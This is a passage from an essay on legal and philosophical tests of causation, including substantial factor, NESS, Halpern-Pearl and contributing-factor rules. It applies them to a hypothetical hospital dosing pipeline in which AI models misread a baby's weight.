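The second stage was *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), in which clients sued their lawyers over work on a business deal. The Supreme Court of California held that, even though the but-for instruction had been replaced, the clients still had to show that they would have avoided the loss but for the lawyers' malpractice.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) gives the wording that jurors now hear. A factor is substantial if a reasonable person would think that it contributed to the harm. It must be more than "remote or trivial", but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The notes advise judges to omit that sentence when each of several independent causes would have been sufficient by itself.

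For a pipeline with duplicated steps, that one sentence can decide the case:

| Conduct in question | If the judge reads the last sentence | If the judge omits it |
|---|---|---|
| The misreading in the original dosing example | Can be a substantial factor | Can be a substantial factor |
| One of three wrong readings in the vote | Cannot be | Can be |
| One of two simultaneous approvals, when one is enough | Cannot be | Can be |

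A judge would probably omit the sentence in the voting variant. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2017), which the notes quote, a California appeal court accepted that the exception also covers three or more causes when "partial combinations" of them are sufficient. Any two of the three misreadings form such a combination. The jurors would then have to decide whether each firm's misreading contributed to the overdose. It is hard to see how one vote in three could be trivial.

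The "remote or trivial" floor is in any case very low. According to the case law in the notes, even "a very minor force" is a substantial factor if it does cause harm. The Judicial Council of California (2026) has since added a 2024 decision to its notes on multiple causes, under which a concurring cause counts "regardless of the extent to which it contributes to the injury". In *Rutherford*, the jurors put only 1.2 per cent of the fault on Owens-Illinois, but the company still faced a judgment of about $179,000. (How courts divide the bill is a separate matter from causation.)

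Defendants have nevertheless tried to use the word "substantial" as an extra requirement. In *Rutherford*, the Supreme Court of California warned against this, because it lets a defendant whose conduct was clearly a but-for cause escape liability by calling its contribution small. A defendant with a small share of the fault should still pay damages, though less.

"Remote" may cause more trouble than "trivial". An appeal court worried that jurors in asbestos cases would take it to mean "long ago", and the asbestos instruction leaves out "remote or trivial" altogether. A juror in the overdose case could make the same mistake and excuse the developer because a year passed between the skipped tests and the baby's illness.

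### Why the Third Restatement dropped the phrase

The Third Restatement removes "substantial factor" from its general rules on causation and uses separate sections for the issues the old test covered. Section 26 makes but-for the ordinary test of factual cause. According to a comment on that section, which the Texas Supreme Court quotes, the old phrase's primary function was to deal with multiple sufficient causes.

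That function now belongs to section 27. If several acts occur and each alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time, each of them counts. Its comments go further and include an act that was not sufficient even by itself, so long as it combined with other people's acts to produce more than enough to cause the harm. The voting variant fits this description, since two wrong readings were enough and there were three. (The idea that a cause can be one necessary part of a sufficient group comes from philosophical work on causation.)

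Section 36 addresses the size of a contribution. When someone's carelessness makes only a trivial contribution to a group of causes under section 27, the harm falls outside that person's scope of liability. The section applies only to overdetermined harm, so the tool vendor in the original dosing example could not use it to argue that its failure was small, because a working flag would have prevented the overdose.

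Some courts have found this clearer. Twenty-seven people who blamed their illnesses on radiation in Uravan, Colorado, relied on the Second Restatement's substantial-factor test, but the federal appeals court turned to a draft of the Third. According to Tort Report (2009), the court ruled against them, holding that they had to show either that the radiation was a but-for cause or that it would have caused the illnesses, alone or with other factors. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts, persuaded by the Third Restatement's reasoning, has also adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

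Sanders and the co-authors, all of whom worked on the Third Restatement, concentrate on what the phrase hides. They list five things that exposure to one company's asbestos might have done:

- nothing at all
- helped to make up a dose that was just enough to cause the disease
- helped to make up a dose that was more than enough
- caused the disease without any help
- made the disease slightly worse

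A jury that finds a product to be "a substantial factor" has not said which of the five roles the product played. The paper accepts that proof is very difficult in asbestos cases, but it favors courts acknowledging the difficulty openly and keeping the but-for test. The paper's list of roles also applies well to the three data vendors, whose mislabelled examples could have played any of the five.

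Defenders of the phrase trust juries to handle it. A leading treatise on torts says it is "neither possible nor desirable" to define "substantial factor" in simpler terms, and both the California and Texas courts quote this with approval. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré objected that nobody could define it. According to the Texas Supreme Court, the torts scholar Leon Green (not the Green who co-wrote the 2008 article) replied that "reasonable" is just as hard to define and juries use it all the time.

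That is a good answer to the complaint that "substantial" is vague, but not to the complaint that it is ambiguous. Jurors who argue over what is reasonable are all arguing about how a careful person would have behaved, while those who argue over what is substantial may be arguing about whether a cause operated at all, how large it was, or whether whoever was behind it deserves blame. The Texas court's own confidence in juries also had limits. It wrote that jurors must have some discretion over what counts as substantial, but then held that no reasonable jury could have found for Bostic's family on the evidence.

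The phrase is unlikely to disappear soon. *Proximate Cause in Civil Damages Act Cases* (2009) argues that it mixes cause in fact with scope of liability, but that courts are unlikely to replace it with the simpler but-for test. California has kept the phrase, and Colorado's legislature used it, with its own definition, in a 2024 AI statute.

### Splitting one tool into ten calls

When jurors judge how large a cause was, their answer can depend on how an engineer divided the pipeline into steps. Suppose the vendor of the checking tool replaces its single call with ten. Each call compares the order with a different part of the dosage table and adds 6 points to a warning score if the dose looks wrong, and the tool flags the order if the score reaches 50. Because the whole table is out of date, none of the calls adds any points and the tool doesn't flag the order, just as before.

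If nine calls had worked, the score would have been 54 and the tool would have raised a flag. With eight, it would have been 48, so any two failures are enough to prevent a flag. Correcting one call would have added only 6 points, so none of the ten failures is a but-for cause. A juror who follows section 433 and counts the other factors will also find that each failed call is one of twelve failures in the pipeline, whereas the old tool's failure to raise a flag was one of three.

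It isn't clear how to measure the size of one failed call's contribution. The call is a tenth of the tool's failures that night, but half of the smallest group of failures that would have silenced the tool. A court applying section 36 would have to decide whether that contribution was trivial, and the section's wording doesn't indicate which fraction to use.

Asbestos cases raise an extreme version of this problem. An expert for Bostic's family agreed that it takes a great many fibres to cause mesothelioma. If courts judged each fibre separately, no defendant would be liable, so they group the fibres by defendant. The Supreme Court of California refers to a "series of exposures" to one company's product, and the Texas Supreme Court requires proof of the dose from the defendant's product.

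The same method works for the ten calls. A court should imagine that the vendor had taken reasonable care by keeping the table up to date. All ten calls would then have added their points, the score would have reached 60, and the tool would have flagged the order. The vendor's carelessness is therefore a but-for cause of the overdose, as it was when the tool made a single call, so redesigning the software doesn't help the vendor.

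A court that groups steps by responsible party should count only the careless ones. Otherwise, a firm that ran forty faultless steps would look like a bigger cause than a firm that ran one careless step. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's general instruction similarly explain that "conduct" refers to the culpable acts or omissions behind the claim. Sometimes grouping should make a party's contribution larger. If the hospital ignored an update to the table and left the pharmacist no time to read orders, the court should consider those failings together.

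Counting by party does not help, however, if ten unrelated firms each supply one of the calls and each has carelessly let its part of the table go out of date. Each firm can then argue that its call would have added only 6 points and the tool would have stayed silent anyway. The firm that assembled the tool might be liable for choosing its suppliers badly, but that does not settle whether the suppliers are liable too. To hold the suppliers liable, a court needs a test that does not depend on the size of each firm's contribution, such as whether a firm's failure was a necessary part of some group of failures that was enough to silence the tool.

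## Philosophical definitions of an actual cause

Philosophers and computer scientists have long studied cases like the ten suppliers, though their examples usually involve rocks, votes and forest fires rather than software. They try to define an actual cause, which is an event that helped bring about one particular outcome. For example, "this misreading led to this baby's overdose" is a claim about an actual cause, unlike the general claim that misread weights lead to overdoses. Courts don't have to adopt any of these definitions, but several of the definitions handle duplicated and backup steps better than the but-for test does.

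### Lewis and chains of dependence

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis made the but-for idea precise and extended it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) summarises his account. Lewis tested whether one event depends on another by comparing our world with the most similar possible world in which the other event is missing. He counted an event as a cause if a chain of events runs from it to the outcome and each event in the chain depends on the one before, even if the outcome does not depend directly on the first event.

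The chain helps with the fallback variant, where the main extraction model returns 84 kg and an equally faulty fallback never runs. If due care would have meant returning an error, the harm does not depend directly on the main model's answer, because the fallback would have supplied the same figure. But the harm does depend on the answer's arrival at the dosing model, which in turn depends on the answer. By then the pipeline has already skipped the fallback, so if the figure had been lost on the way, the dosing model would have had no weight to multiply. The chain is complete, so the main model's answer is a cause.

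Lewis's chains of dependence fail to identify the cause if the hospital calls both models at once and uses whichever answer comes first. If the first answer had gone missing at any point, the second would have replaced it a moment later, so the harm does not depend on any step along the way. Halpern and Pearl use the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it first, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle, yet no chain of dependence connects her throw to the broken glass. Lewis's chains also fail in the majority vote, because removing one of three wrong readings still leaves a wrong majority at every later stage.

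If causation always passes along a chain, too many events can also count as causes. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, Billy is in hospital with a disease that is not fatal. One dose of medicine cures him and two would kill him. Monday's doctor gives a dose, which causes Tuesday's doctor to withhold one, and withholding it keeps Billy alive. Monday's dose would then count as a cause of Billy's survival, although he would have lived without it. Similarly, if a misreading sets off a flag and the flag leads a pharmacist to correct the order, the misreading would count as a cause of the baby's safety.

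### Hart and Honoré

In their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré drew common-sense principles from how lawyers use causal words, which they thought followed ordinary usage. Their central principle was that a later voluntary act, or an abnormal coincidence, often breaks the causal connection between a wrong and a harm.

*Factual Causation*, by Stapleton, objects that courts often impose liability despite such an intervention. Courts sometimes excuse an earlier wrongdoer when lightning intervenes and sometimes do not, and Hart and Honoré did not explain why. Stapleton thinks the difference depends on reasons for limiting liability, which judges are tempted to leave out when they can simply say that something did or did not "cause" the harm.

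That objection concerns scope of liability. Hart and Honoré's work on factual causation has lasted better. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) credits them with the original version of the test that the law professor Richard Wright later developed and that is now probably the best-known alternative to the but-for test.

### Wright's NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* formulates it, A is a cause of B if there is a set S of events, including A, such that

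- every event in S actually occurred,
- S is sufficient for B, and
- S without A is not sufficient for B.

The event must be necessary for the set to guarantee the harm, even if the harm would have happened without the event. In the voting variant, let S = {E1, E2, K, P}, where E1 and E2 are misreadings, K is the checking tool's failure to raise a warning, and P is the pharmacist's approval. S guarantees the overdose whatever the third model reads. Without E1, the remaining set {E2, K, P} does not guarantee it, because the other two models might have read 8.4 kg. E1 is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are E2 and E3, because any two misreadings are enough.

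Under this test, each of the ten suppliers' failures is also a cause, however small, because any two failures are enough to prevent a flag. A set containing two failed calls, the misreading and the approval is sufficient for the overdose, and removing either call would make it insufficient.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, note that NESS admits an enormous number of causes. Suppose a railway worker fails to pull a switch and two trains collide. A truly sufficient set has to include the fact that nobody was supervising the worker, so even Bill Gates's failure to supervise the worker counts as a cause. Wright answers that courts need consider only the wrongful conditions, which seems right. The but-for test has a similar problem, since it counts working networks and correct multiplications as causes, and courts still use it.

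Preemption is harder to handle. In Wright's example, a ship cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed across the river, and a second collapsed bridge farther up would have stopped it anyway. Wright argues that the second collapse is not a cause because it would delay the ship only if the ship reached it, and the ship never did. By the same argument, the unused fallback's fault is not a cause. The fault would lead to an overdose only if the fallback ran, and it never ran, so the set of conditions containing both was never complete.

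Fumerton and Kress reply that another set of facts guarantees that the ship would not reach port: the second bridge had collapsed, the ship was downstream of it, and there was no other route. This set does not include whether the ship got as far as the second bridge.

Their reply also applies to the pipeline. Suppose the main model can return only 84 kg or an error on this record. Then a faulty fallback, a silent tool and a careless approval guarantee the overdose, because the answer is wrong whether it comes from the main model or the fallback. All three conditions were present that night. Without the fallback's fault, the other two would not guarantee the overdose, because the main model might have returned an error and a sound fallback would then have read 8.4 kg. The fallback's fault is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, even though the fallback never ran.

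Wright could insist that the set must be causally sufficient, meaning that it must actually bring about the harm and not merely guarantee it. Fumerton and Kress consider this reply but think it risks circularity, because it uses causing to define a cause. The test depends heavily on the meaning of "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* criticizes the test for not defining the word, and Beckers (2021) offers six definitions in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*.

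One way to make the word precise is to look at each mechanism separately, as *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) does by finding the sufficient set within the equation for the effect itself. The dosing model takes its weight from the main model or from the fallback's output. The fallback produced no output, so its fault could not reach the dose. The definition still relies on equations that describe causal mechanisms, which would disappoint a philosopher who wanted to explain causation in terms of something else. A court has a more modest aim, so it can accept from the code that a model nobody called passed nothing on, and then use NESS to decide which of the models that ran were causes. Fumerton and Kress themselves allow that a version of the test based on causal sufficiency could be valuable.

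### Stapleton's extended but-for test

Stapleton also thinks necessity is too narrow, but prefers to avoid sufficient sets. In an example from *Factual Causation* that exactly matches the voting variant, three people separately lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over the edge. Any two pushes would have been enough, so no single push was necessary or sufficient. Stapleton says each push contributed by forming part of the total force, and that contribution, not necessity, is the basic causal relation in law. Stapleton's *Unnecessary Causes* calls such a mechanism "over-subscribed".

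In *Factual Causation*, Stapleton treated NESS as a useful algorithm for identifying a contribution. Stapleton (2015), in *An 'Extended But-For' Test for the Causal Relation*, proposed a replacement that would let judges keep a familiar question and avoid theories of sufficiency. *Unnecessary and Insufficient Factual Causes* (2023) argues that the extended test matches what courts already do, and cites a unanimous 2021 decision of the UK Supreme Court, *Financial Conduct Authority v. Arch Insurance*. Wright (2023), in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, calls the modified but-for tests versions of NESS and considers all of them "deficient". Stapleton and Wright both accept that a factor can be a cause without being necessary for the harm, so for the three misreadings they disagree mostly about how to explain the result.

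Stapleton also distinguishes factual causation from "damage". Suppose two of the three extraction firms took every reasonable precaution and their models misread the weight anyway, while the third firm was careless. The third misreading contributed to the overdose, but the baby would still have been harmed if nobody had done anything wrong. In a parallel example about committee votes, Stapleton concludes that the wrongful vote is a factual cause but has not caused "damage", because the victim is no worse off than if everyone had behaved properly. By the same reasoning, the careless firm has a defence if the other firms' errors were innocent, but not if those firms were careless too.

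### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl express the problem in structural models. A model M consists of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of others. Background facts, written u, set the starting values. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so in the voting variant the three readings determine the majority, not the reverse. To model a change, one replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculates every variable that depends on it.

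Let X = x be a possible cause, which may cover one variable or several, and let φ be the outcome. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the model with those background facts, and [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true if X were set to x′. The definition known by the year of its journal publication, 2005, has these conditions:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and φ. Both the possible cause and the outcome actually happened.
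- **AC2(a):** the variables can be split into two groups, Z (which contains X) and W, with alternative values x′ and w′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] not-φ. In some imagined situation, changing X prevents the outcome.
- **AC2(b):** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for actual values. With X as it really was, the outcome still happens, even if only some of the imagined changes occur and any of the variables in Z return to their actual values.
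- **AC3:** no smaller part of X meets these conditions. This removes irrelevant extras, such as a sneeze at the moment someone lit a match.

Halpern and Pearl describe this version as preliminary but very close to their final one. AC2(a) is a but-for test in a changed situation, and AC2(b) rules out changes that interfere with the process that actually led to the outcome.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, keeps AC1 and AC3 but replaces both halves of AC2 with a single condition:

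- **AC2(aᵐ):** there is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ. Changing X would have prevented the outcome if the variables in W had stayed exactly as they were.

The later version therefore lets us hold other variables fixed but not change them. Every but-for cause is a cause under both versions, so they differ only in cases where the but-for test fails.

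### Votes and fallbacks under the two versions

In the voting variant, E1 is a cause under the 2005 definition. If E3 is in W and the third model is set to read correctly, a correct reading by the first model makes the majority 8.4 kg and the baby is safe, which satisfies AC2(a). If the first model misreads, it agrees with the second and the overdose happens, whether or not the third model's reading returns to 84 kg. This satisfies AC2(b). The same argument works for E2 and E3.

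Under the 2015 definition, E1 is not a cause by itself. If we correct it while holding any of the other variables at their actual values, the other two models still outvote the corrected one. Correcting E1 and E2 together changes the majority, but correcting either alone does not, so the pair is a cause, as are the other two pairs. All three misreadings together are not a cause, because AC3 excludes the unnecessary third one. Each misreading is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He suggests that everyday speech often uses "cause" for such a part, and a court could sensibly do the same.

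NESS and the 2015 definition both use pairs here partly by coincidence. NESS uses sets of failures that are enough to produce the harm, while the 2015 definition uses sets of changes that are enough to prevent it. With the ten-call tool, two failures are enough to prevent a flag, but nine calls must work to raise one. Each group of nine failures is therefore a cause under the 2015 definition, and every supplier is still part of such a group.

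The fallback variant needs a few more letters. As before, let A mean that the main model returns 84 kg and B that the fallback would do so if called. Let D mean that the fallback runs, and G that it supplies 84 kg. If the main model's only alternative is to return an error, the equations are

D = not A

G = D and B

H = (A or G) and K and P.

In fact A, B, K and P were true, and D and G were false. Under the 2015 definition, we freeze G as false because the fallback did not supply a weight. If A then becomes false, the dosing model receives nothing and there is no overdose, so A is a cause. B is not, because changing it makes no difference while A is true, whatever else we freeze. The 2005 definition gives the same result. Halpern identifies Suzy's rock as the cause of the broken bottle in the same way, by keeping fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

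By Halpern and Pearl's definition, the main model's answer caused the overdose, but a claimant in negligence may be complaining that the model guessed when it should have returned an error. In one of their readings of that comparison, "84 kg rather than an error" caused the harm only if returning an error would have prevented it with nothing else held fixed. An error would not have prevented it, so a developer could accept that the answer caused the overdose and still argue that its own carelessness made no difference.

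### Verdicts that depend on the variables

Under these definitions, something can be a cause only relative to a model, and whoever builds the model has to choose its variables. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a hospital where one doctor forgets to treat a patient. The failures of the 99 other doctors who could have stepped in also count as causes, but only if the model includes those doctors.

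Adding a few variables to the causal model can also change the result. Suppose a pipeline records whether the three extraction models agreed unanimously or split two to one, and the causal model has a variable for unanimous error and one for each possible split. The vote was unanimous, so the split variables are all false. If we hold them false and correct E1, the error is no longer unanimous and, by stipulation, there was no split, so nothing produces the wrong majority. The first misreading is now a full cause under the 2015 definition, whereas without the added variables it was only part of one. Halpern reaches the same result with lightning and a dropped match, and regards it as a virtue, because including those variables indicates that we care how the fire happened. A defendant might object to its status depending on a field in a log.

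The 2005 definition has a similar problem. If we leave out G and write H = (A or (D and B)) and K and P, the unused fallback's fault becomes a cause. This is because we can set A to false and D to true, which makes the harm depend on B, and without G no variable records that the fallback never supplied a weight. The 2015 definition gives the right answer with or without G.

The possible values of a variable also matter. Halpern imagines company A dumping 100 kg of pollutant into a river and company B dumping 60 kg, after which the fish die.

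| Amount needed to kill the fish | But-for causes | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Both companies | Both companies | Both companies |
| 80 kg | Company A | Company A, and also B if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kg | Company A |
| 50 kg | Neither | Both companies | The two together, with each as part of the cause |

It seems odd that company B's status in the middle row depends on what company A could have done but didn't. The same question arises in the bank example, where the faulty model wrongly added 15 points to a total of 90, when 50 was enough to freeze the account. Under the 2005 definition, its error is a cause if the other scores could have come to between 35 and 49. Halpern isn't sure of the right answer for the river, and suggests measuring each company's degree of responsibility or blame instead.

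Halpern and Pearl reply that arguing over which model best represents the facts is exactly what lawyers should be doing. That is reasonable when each side can explain why a variable belongs in the model, but the method does not determine which model to use. Testing definitions against examples may also not settle which definition to use. Beckers argues that this strategy alone has been unable to produce a consensus.

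### The same equation with different verdicts

A harder objection is that two situations can have identical equations and still seem to require different answers. Suppose two pharmacists approve an order at the same moment, and the order goes out if either approves. Now suppose the baby is safe if either the extraction model reads the weight correctly or the checking tool has an up-to-date table, and both are true. The equations have the same form. Most people would say that both approvals helped to release the order, but few would say that the table saved the baby, since the baby was never in danger.

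Halpern discusses a similar case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival. Under the 2015 definition, it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision. Halpern had already concluded from such problems, in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), that structural equations leave out some of what matters to causation.

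Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock propose a solution that adds information about what is normal. They rank possible situations by normality, and an imagined situation can help show that something is a cause only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. A situation with poison in the coffee and no antidote does not meet that standard, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause, but one in which neither pharmacist approves an overdose does meet it, so the approvals remain causes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) adds that the ranking lets causation come in degrees and can explain why people who agree on the equations still disagree about the cause, since they may have different ideas of what is normal.

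It is hard to decide what "normal" should mean. If it means what usually happens, a bad habit can be excused because it is widespread. Where pharmacists nearly always approve orders without reading them, a world in which one of them reads the order may be less normal than the actual world, so the careless approval would no longer count as a cause. Defining normality by what people ought to do avoids this problem, but then the judge has to decide what the pharmacist's duties were before deciding what caused the overdose. Wright wants factual causation to be free of such judgments, and Stapleton insists that whether a breach contributed to a harm is a matter of objective fact.

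Courts probably need defaults less than philosophers do, because negligence law already assesses duty and carelessness separately from causation. Those stages would rule out a claim against a vendor for keeping its table up to date. Adding norms to the causal test would mean considering the same question twice.

### Does software settle the list of variables?

Causal models are easier to agree on for agent pipelines than for physical events. Experts may disagree about which variables matter in a forest fire and how they interact, but in a pipeline the equation for the vote is a line of code. The trace shows which calls ran and what they returned, so both sides should be able to agree that the fallback was never called. Loops and retries are also manageable, because Halpern and Pearl can treat the same step at different times as different variables, and most traces have timestamps.

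The code gives an agreed list of steps, but a negligence claim is about conduct. The developer skipped tests, the vendor failed to update its table, and the hospital decided to give pharmacists only a few seconds per order. These all happened before the run and may not appear in the trace, so someone has to add them to the causal model and estimate how they affected the steps. The code also does little to explain why a language model read a faint decimal point as it did.

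The list is also controlled by one party, the vendor, which chooses whether extraction is one call or four and whether the log records a split vote. Under NESS, these choices usually make little difference, since a misreading remains a cause however finely the vendor divides the work. Under the 2015 definition, they can turn part of a cause into a full cause. A court could reduce the problem by treating parts of causes as causes and by building its model around the careless acts in the claim, including only the steps needed to trace their effects. The software would then supply reliable equations for a model whose main variables come from the law.

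Testing one event under the 2015 definition may require trying every possible combination of other variables to freeze, which is just over a million combinations with 20 other steps. Halpern proves that even this single-event problem is NP-complete, like many difficult search problems. The short pipelines in this example are easy to check by hand, but a trace with hundreds of steps would need simplifying first.

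### Random outputs and sufficiency

Fumerton and Kress raise one more problem for NESS. Jones plants a bomb in your house that will explode when a radioactive element decays. The element has a half-life of a thousand years but happens to decay after five minutes. Planting the bomb did not guarantee an explosion, or even make one likely in your lifetime, so it was not part of a sufficient set, but it was obviously a cause. The but-for test gives the right answer here. However, if a neighbour has also planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later, neither test identifies Jones's bomb as a cause of the house's destruction.

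Language models seem to raise the same difficulty, because their answers can vary from run to run. Halpern and Pearl keep their equations deterministic and assign probabilities to the background facts instead. In the bomb example, the moment of decay becomes a background fact. Given that moment, planting the first bomb was enough to cause the explosion, and we can hold fixed the fact that the second bomb never exploded, so the first bomb is a cause. Likewise, once we know from the trace that the extraction model returned 84 kg, it doesn't matter how likely that answer was. The recorded answer, the silent tool and the approval were together sufficient for the overdose.

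Randomness is a bigger problem one stage earlier, in the link between the developer's carelessness and the wrong answer. Models typically choose words using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the log includes the seed, an engineer may be able to reproduce the misreading. To judge whether the carelessness made a difference, it is more informative to measure how often a properly tested model reads the record correctly, such as 7 times in 10, than to run that model once with the same seed. A different model assigns different probabilities to each word, so the same random numbers may lead to a different answer for reasons unrelated to the fault.

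With a single model, a court can turn that rate into an answer on the balance of probabilities. With three models, suppose that all three firms were careless, and that with due care each model would independently have read the record correctly 7 times in 10. If two firms had taken care, both of their models would have needed to be right to outvote the third, a chance of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If all three had taken care, the chance of at least two correct readings would have been about 78 per cent. So care by any two firms would probably not have prevented the overdose, but care by all three probably would have. If we adapt the 2015 definition by asking what would probably have happened, the cause is now the carelessness of all three firms instead of any two. At 8 correct readings in 10, care by two firms would have had a 64 per cent chance of preventing the harm, so the carelessness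 of any two is again a cause. Each firm's carelessness is part of a cause at either rate.

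## "Contributing factor" and "material contribution"

Under some American statutes and a line of English cases, a claimant can win without proving but-for causation. The statutes require only that the defendant's conduct played some part in the result, and several call such conduct a "contributing factor". In the English cases, a breach of duty need only have made a "material contribution" to the harm, meaning more than a trivial one. Both rules look promising for a claimant suing three firms whose models all read 84 kg, because each wrong reading was clearly part of the majority.

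### Any part, however small

The Federal Employers' Liability Act makes railways liable to their workers for injuries "resulting in whole or in part" from the railways' negligence. Congress passed the Act in 1908, a year in which railways had 281,645 casualties, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. McBride* (2011).

The Court had settled what those words mean in *Rogers v. Missouri Pacific* (1957). Rogers was burning weeds beside the track when a passing train fanned the flames towards him, and he slipped on sloping gravel as he tried to escape. The Missouri Supreme Court threw out the jury's verdict in his favour, reasoning that the fire was extraordinary and unconnected with the gravel. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the only causal question was whether the railway's negligence had played any part, "even the slightest", in producing the injury.

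CSX tried to narrow that rule. Robert McBride, a CSX locomotive engineer, had protested that an unusual set of engines was unsafe because he would have to use a hand-operated brake constantly. The company told him to take the train anyway, and about ten hours into the run he injured his hand on the brake. A jury put his damages at $275,000, less a third for his own negligence. CSX argued that the jury should also have been required to find proximate cause, and that *Rogers* covered only injuries with several causes. The Court rejected both arguments, five to four. In a passage that only four Justices joined, Justice Ginsburg cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people took "proximate cause" to mean "approximate cause" or "estimated cause".

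The dissenters feared that railways would now have to pay for every remote but-for cause. The majority replied that *Rogers* had produced no absurd awards in fifty years, and it pointed to claims that judges had dismissed. In one, a railway had failed to provide a lavatory for female employees, and a suitcase injured a worker who was looking for one in a passenger car. The railway's failure was arguably a but-for cause, since she would not otherwise have been in the car, but the court held that it had not caused the injury. The "any part" test can therefore exclude a necessary condition that merely put someone where the injury happened, so it is not just an easier version of the but-for test.

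Neither Rogers nor McBride was hurt by duplicate causes, so the Court did not have to decide whether negligence can play a part in an injury that would have happened without it. The wording suggests that it can. The Ninth Circuit's *6.4 FELA—Causation*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, includes negligence that operated "in combination with some other cause". On that reading, each of the three wrong votes and each of the ten suppliers' failed calls would pass, since the size of the part does not matter. The fallback model that never ran would not, because it played no part.

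### A contributing factor, then the employer's answer

Whistleblower law combines a low first threshold with a demanding defence. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars public companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud. A claim under the Act has two stages:

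1. The employee must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the complaint was a contributing factor in the dismissal.
2. The employer then loses unless it proves, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

A jury found for Murray, who was awarded $903,300. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not required proof of retaliatory intent. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that Murray did not have to prove that anyone at UBS bore him ill will. The Court thought the second stage protected innocent employers well enough, because it compares the whistleblower with an otherwise identical employee who reported nothing. It accepted that this gives employers less protection than some other discrimination statutes do, and said Congress had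 intended that.

UBS then appealed to the Second Circuit again, challenging the definition of "contributing factor". The trial judge had told jurors that it meant something that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), two of the three appeals judges found this too broad and threw out the verdict again. "Tended to" might lead jurors to ask whether complaints generally get people dismissed, when the question was whether Murray's complaint had helped to get him dismissed. "Affect in any way" could cover influences that did not favour dismissal. For example, a complaint might lead a company to consult its lawyers before dismissing the whistleblower for unrelated reasons, which would affect how the dismissal happened without contributing to it.

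In his petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), Murray counted eight appeals courts that had adopted the wording the Second Circuit rejected. The Second Circuit had answered that those courts were not deciding how to word jury instructions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so the disagreement remains unresolved.

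The difference between tending to cause harm and contributing to a particular harm would matter a good deal in a pipeline, because engineers' evidence is often about tendencies. An extraction model that misreads 10 records in 1,000 tends to cause dosing errors, but a claimant also needs to show that it misread the injured baby's weight. A step can also affect an outcome without contributing to the harm in it. A logging call that delays the order by a minute changes when the baby gets the drug, but not the dose.

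Murray's jurors also had trouble separating the contributions to an organisation's decision, which can evidently be as hard as separating those in a chain of model calls. During deliberations, they sent the judge a note asking whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or everyone who had contributed to it, perhaps only by not fighting for Murray. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of his complaint had, because of it, affected the decision.

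### What the second stage changes

Let q be the probability that the harm would have happened even if the defendant had taken care. Under the ordinary rule, the claimant needs q to be below 50 per cent. Under a two-stage rule, a claimant who has shown a contribution wins unless the defendant proves that q is high enough to meet the "clear and convincing" standard. That standard has no agreed numerical value, so 75 per cent is only an illustration. The table uses error rates from the earlier examples.

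| Careless conduct | q | Ordinary but-for rule | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer skipped its tests, and a tested model would misread such records 2 times in 10 | 20% | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |
| The hospital bought its model without comparing it with a rival, which misreads such records 6 times in 10 | 60% | Claimant loses | Claimant wins |
| One of three firms supplied a model that misread the weight, and the other two models would have outvoted a correct reading | 100% | Claimant loses | Claimant loses |

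The two-stage rule helps in the middle row, where nobody can be sure what would have happened, but it doesn't help the claimant in the last row. There, each firm can prove, with unusually good evidence, that the other two models would have produced the overdose anyway. The second stage is the but-for test with the burden of proof reversed, so it still fails when causes are duplicated. A legislature that borrowed this framework for voting models would have to stop each firm from relying on the other firms' carelessness.

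### Divisible and indivisible injury

The English rule comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, after breathing silica dust from two sources at work, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. He could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable because that dust had materially contributed to the disease.

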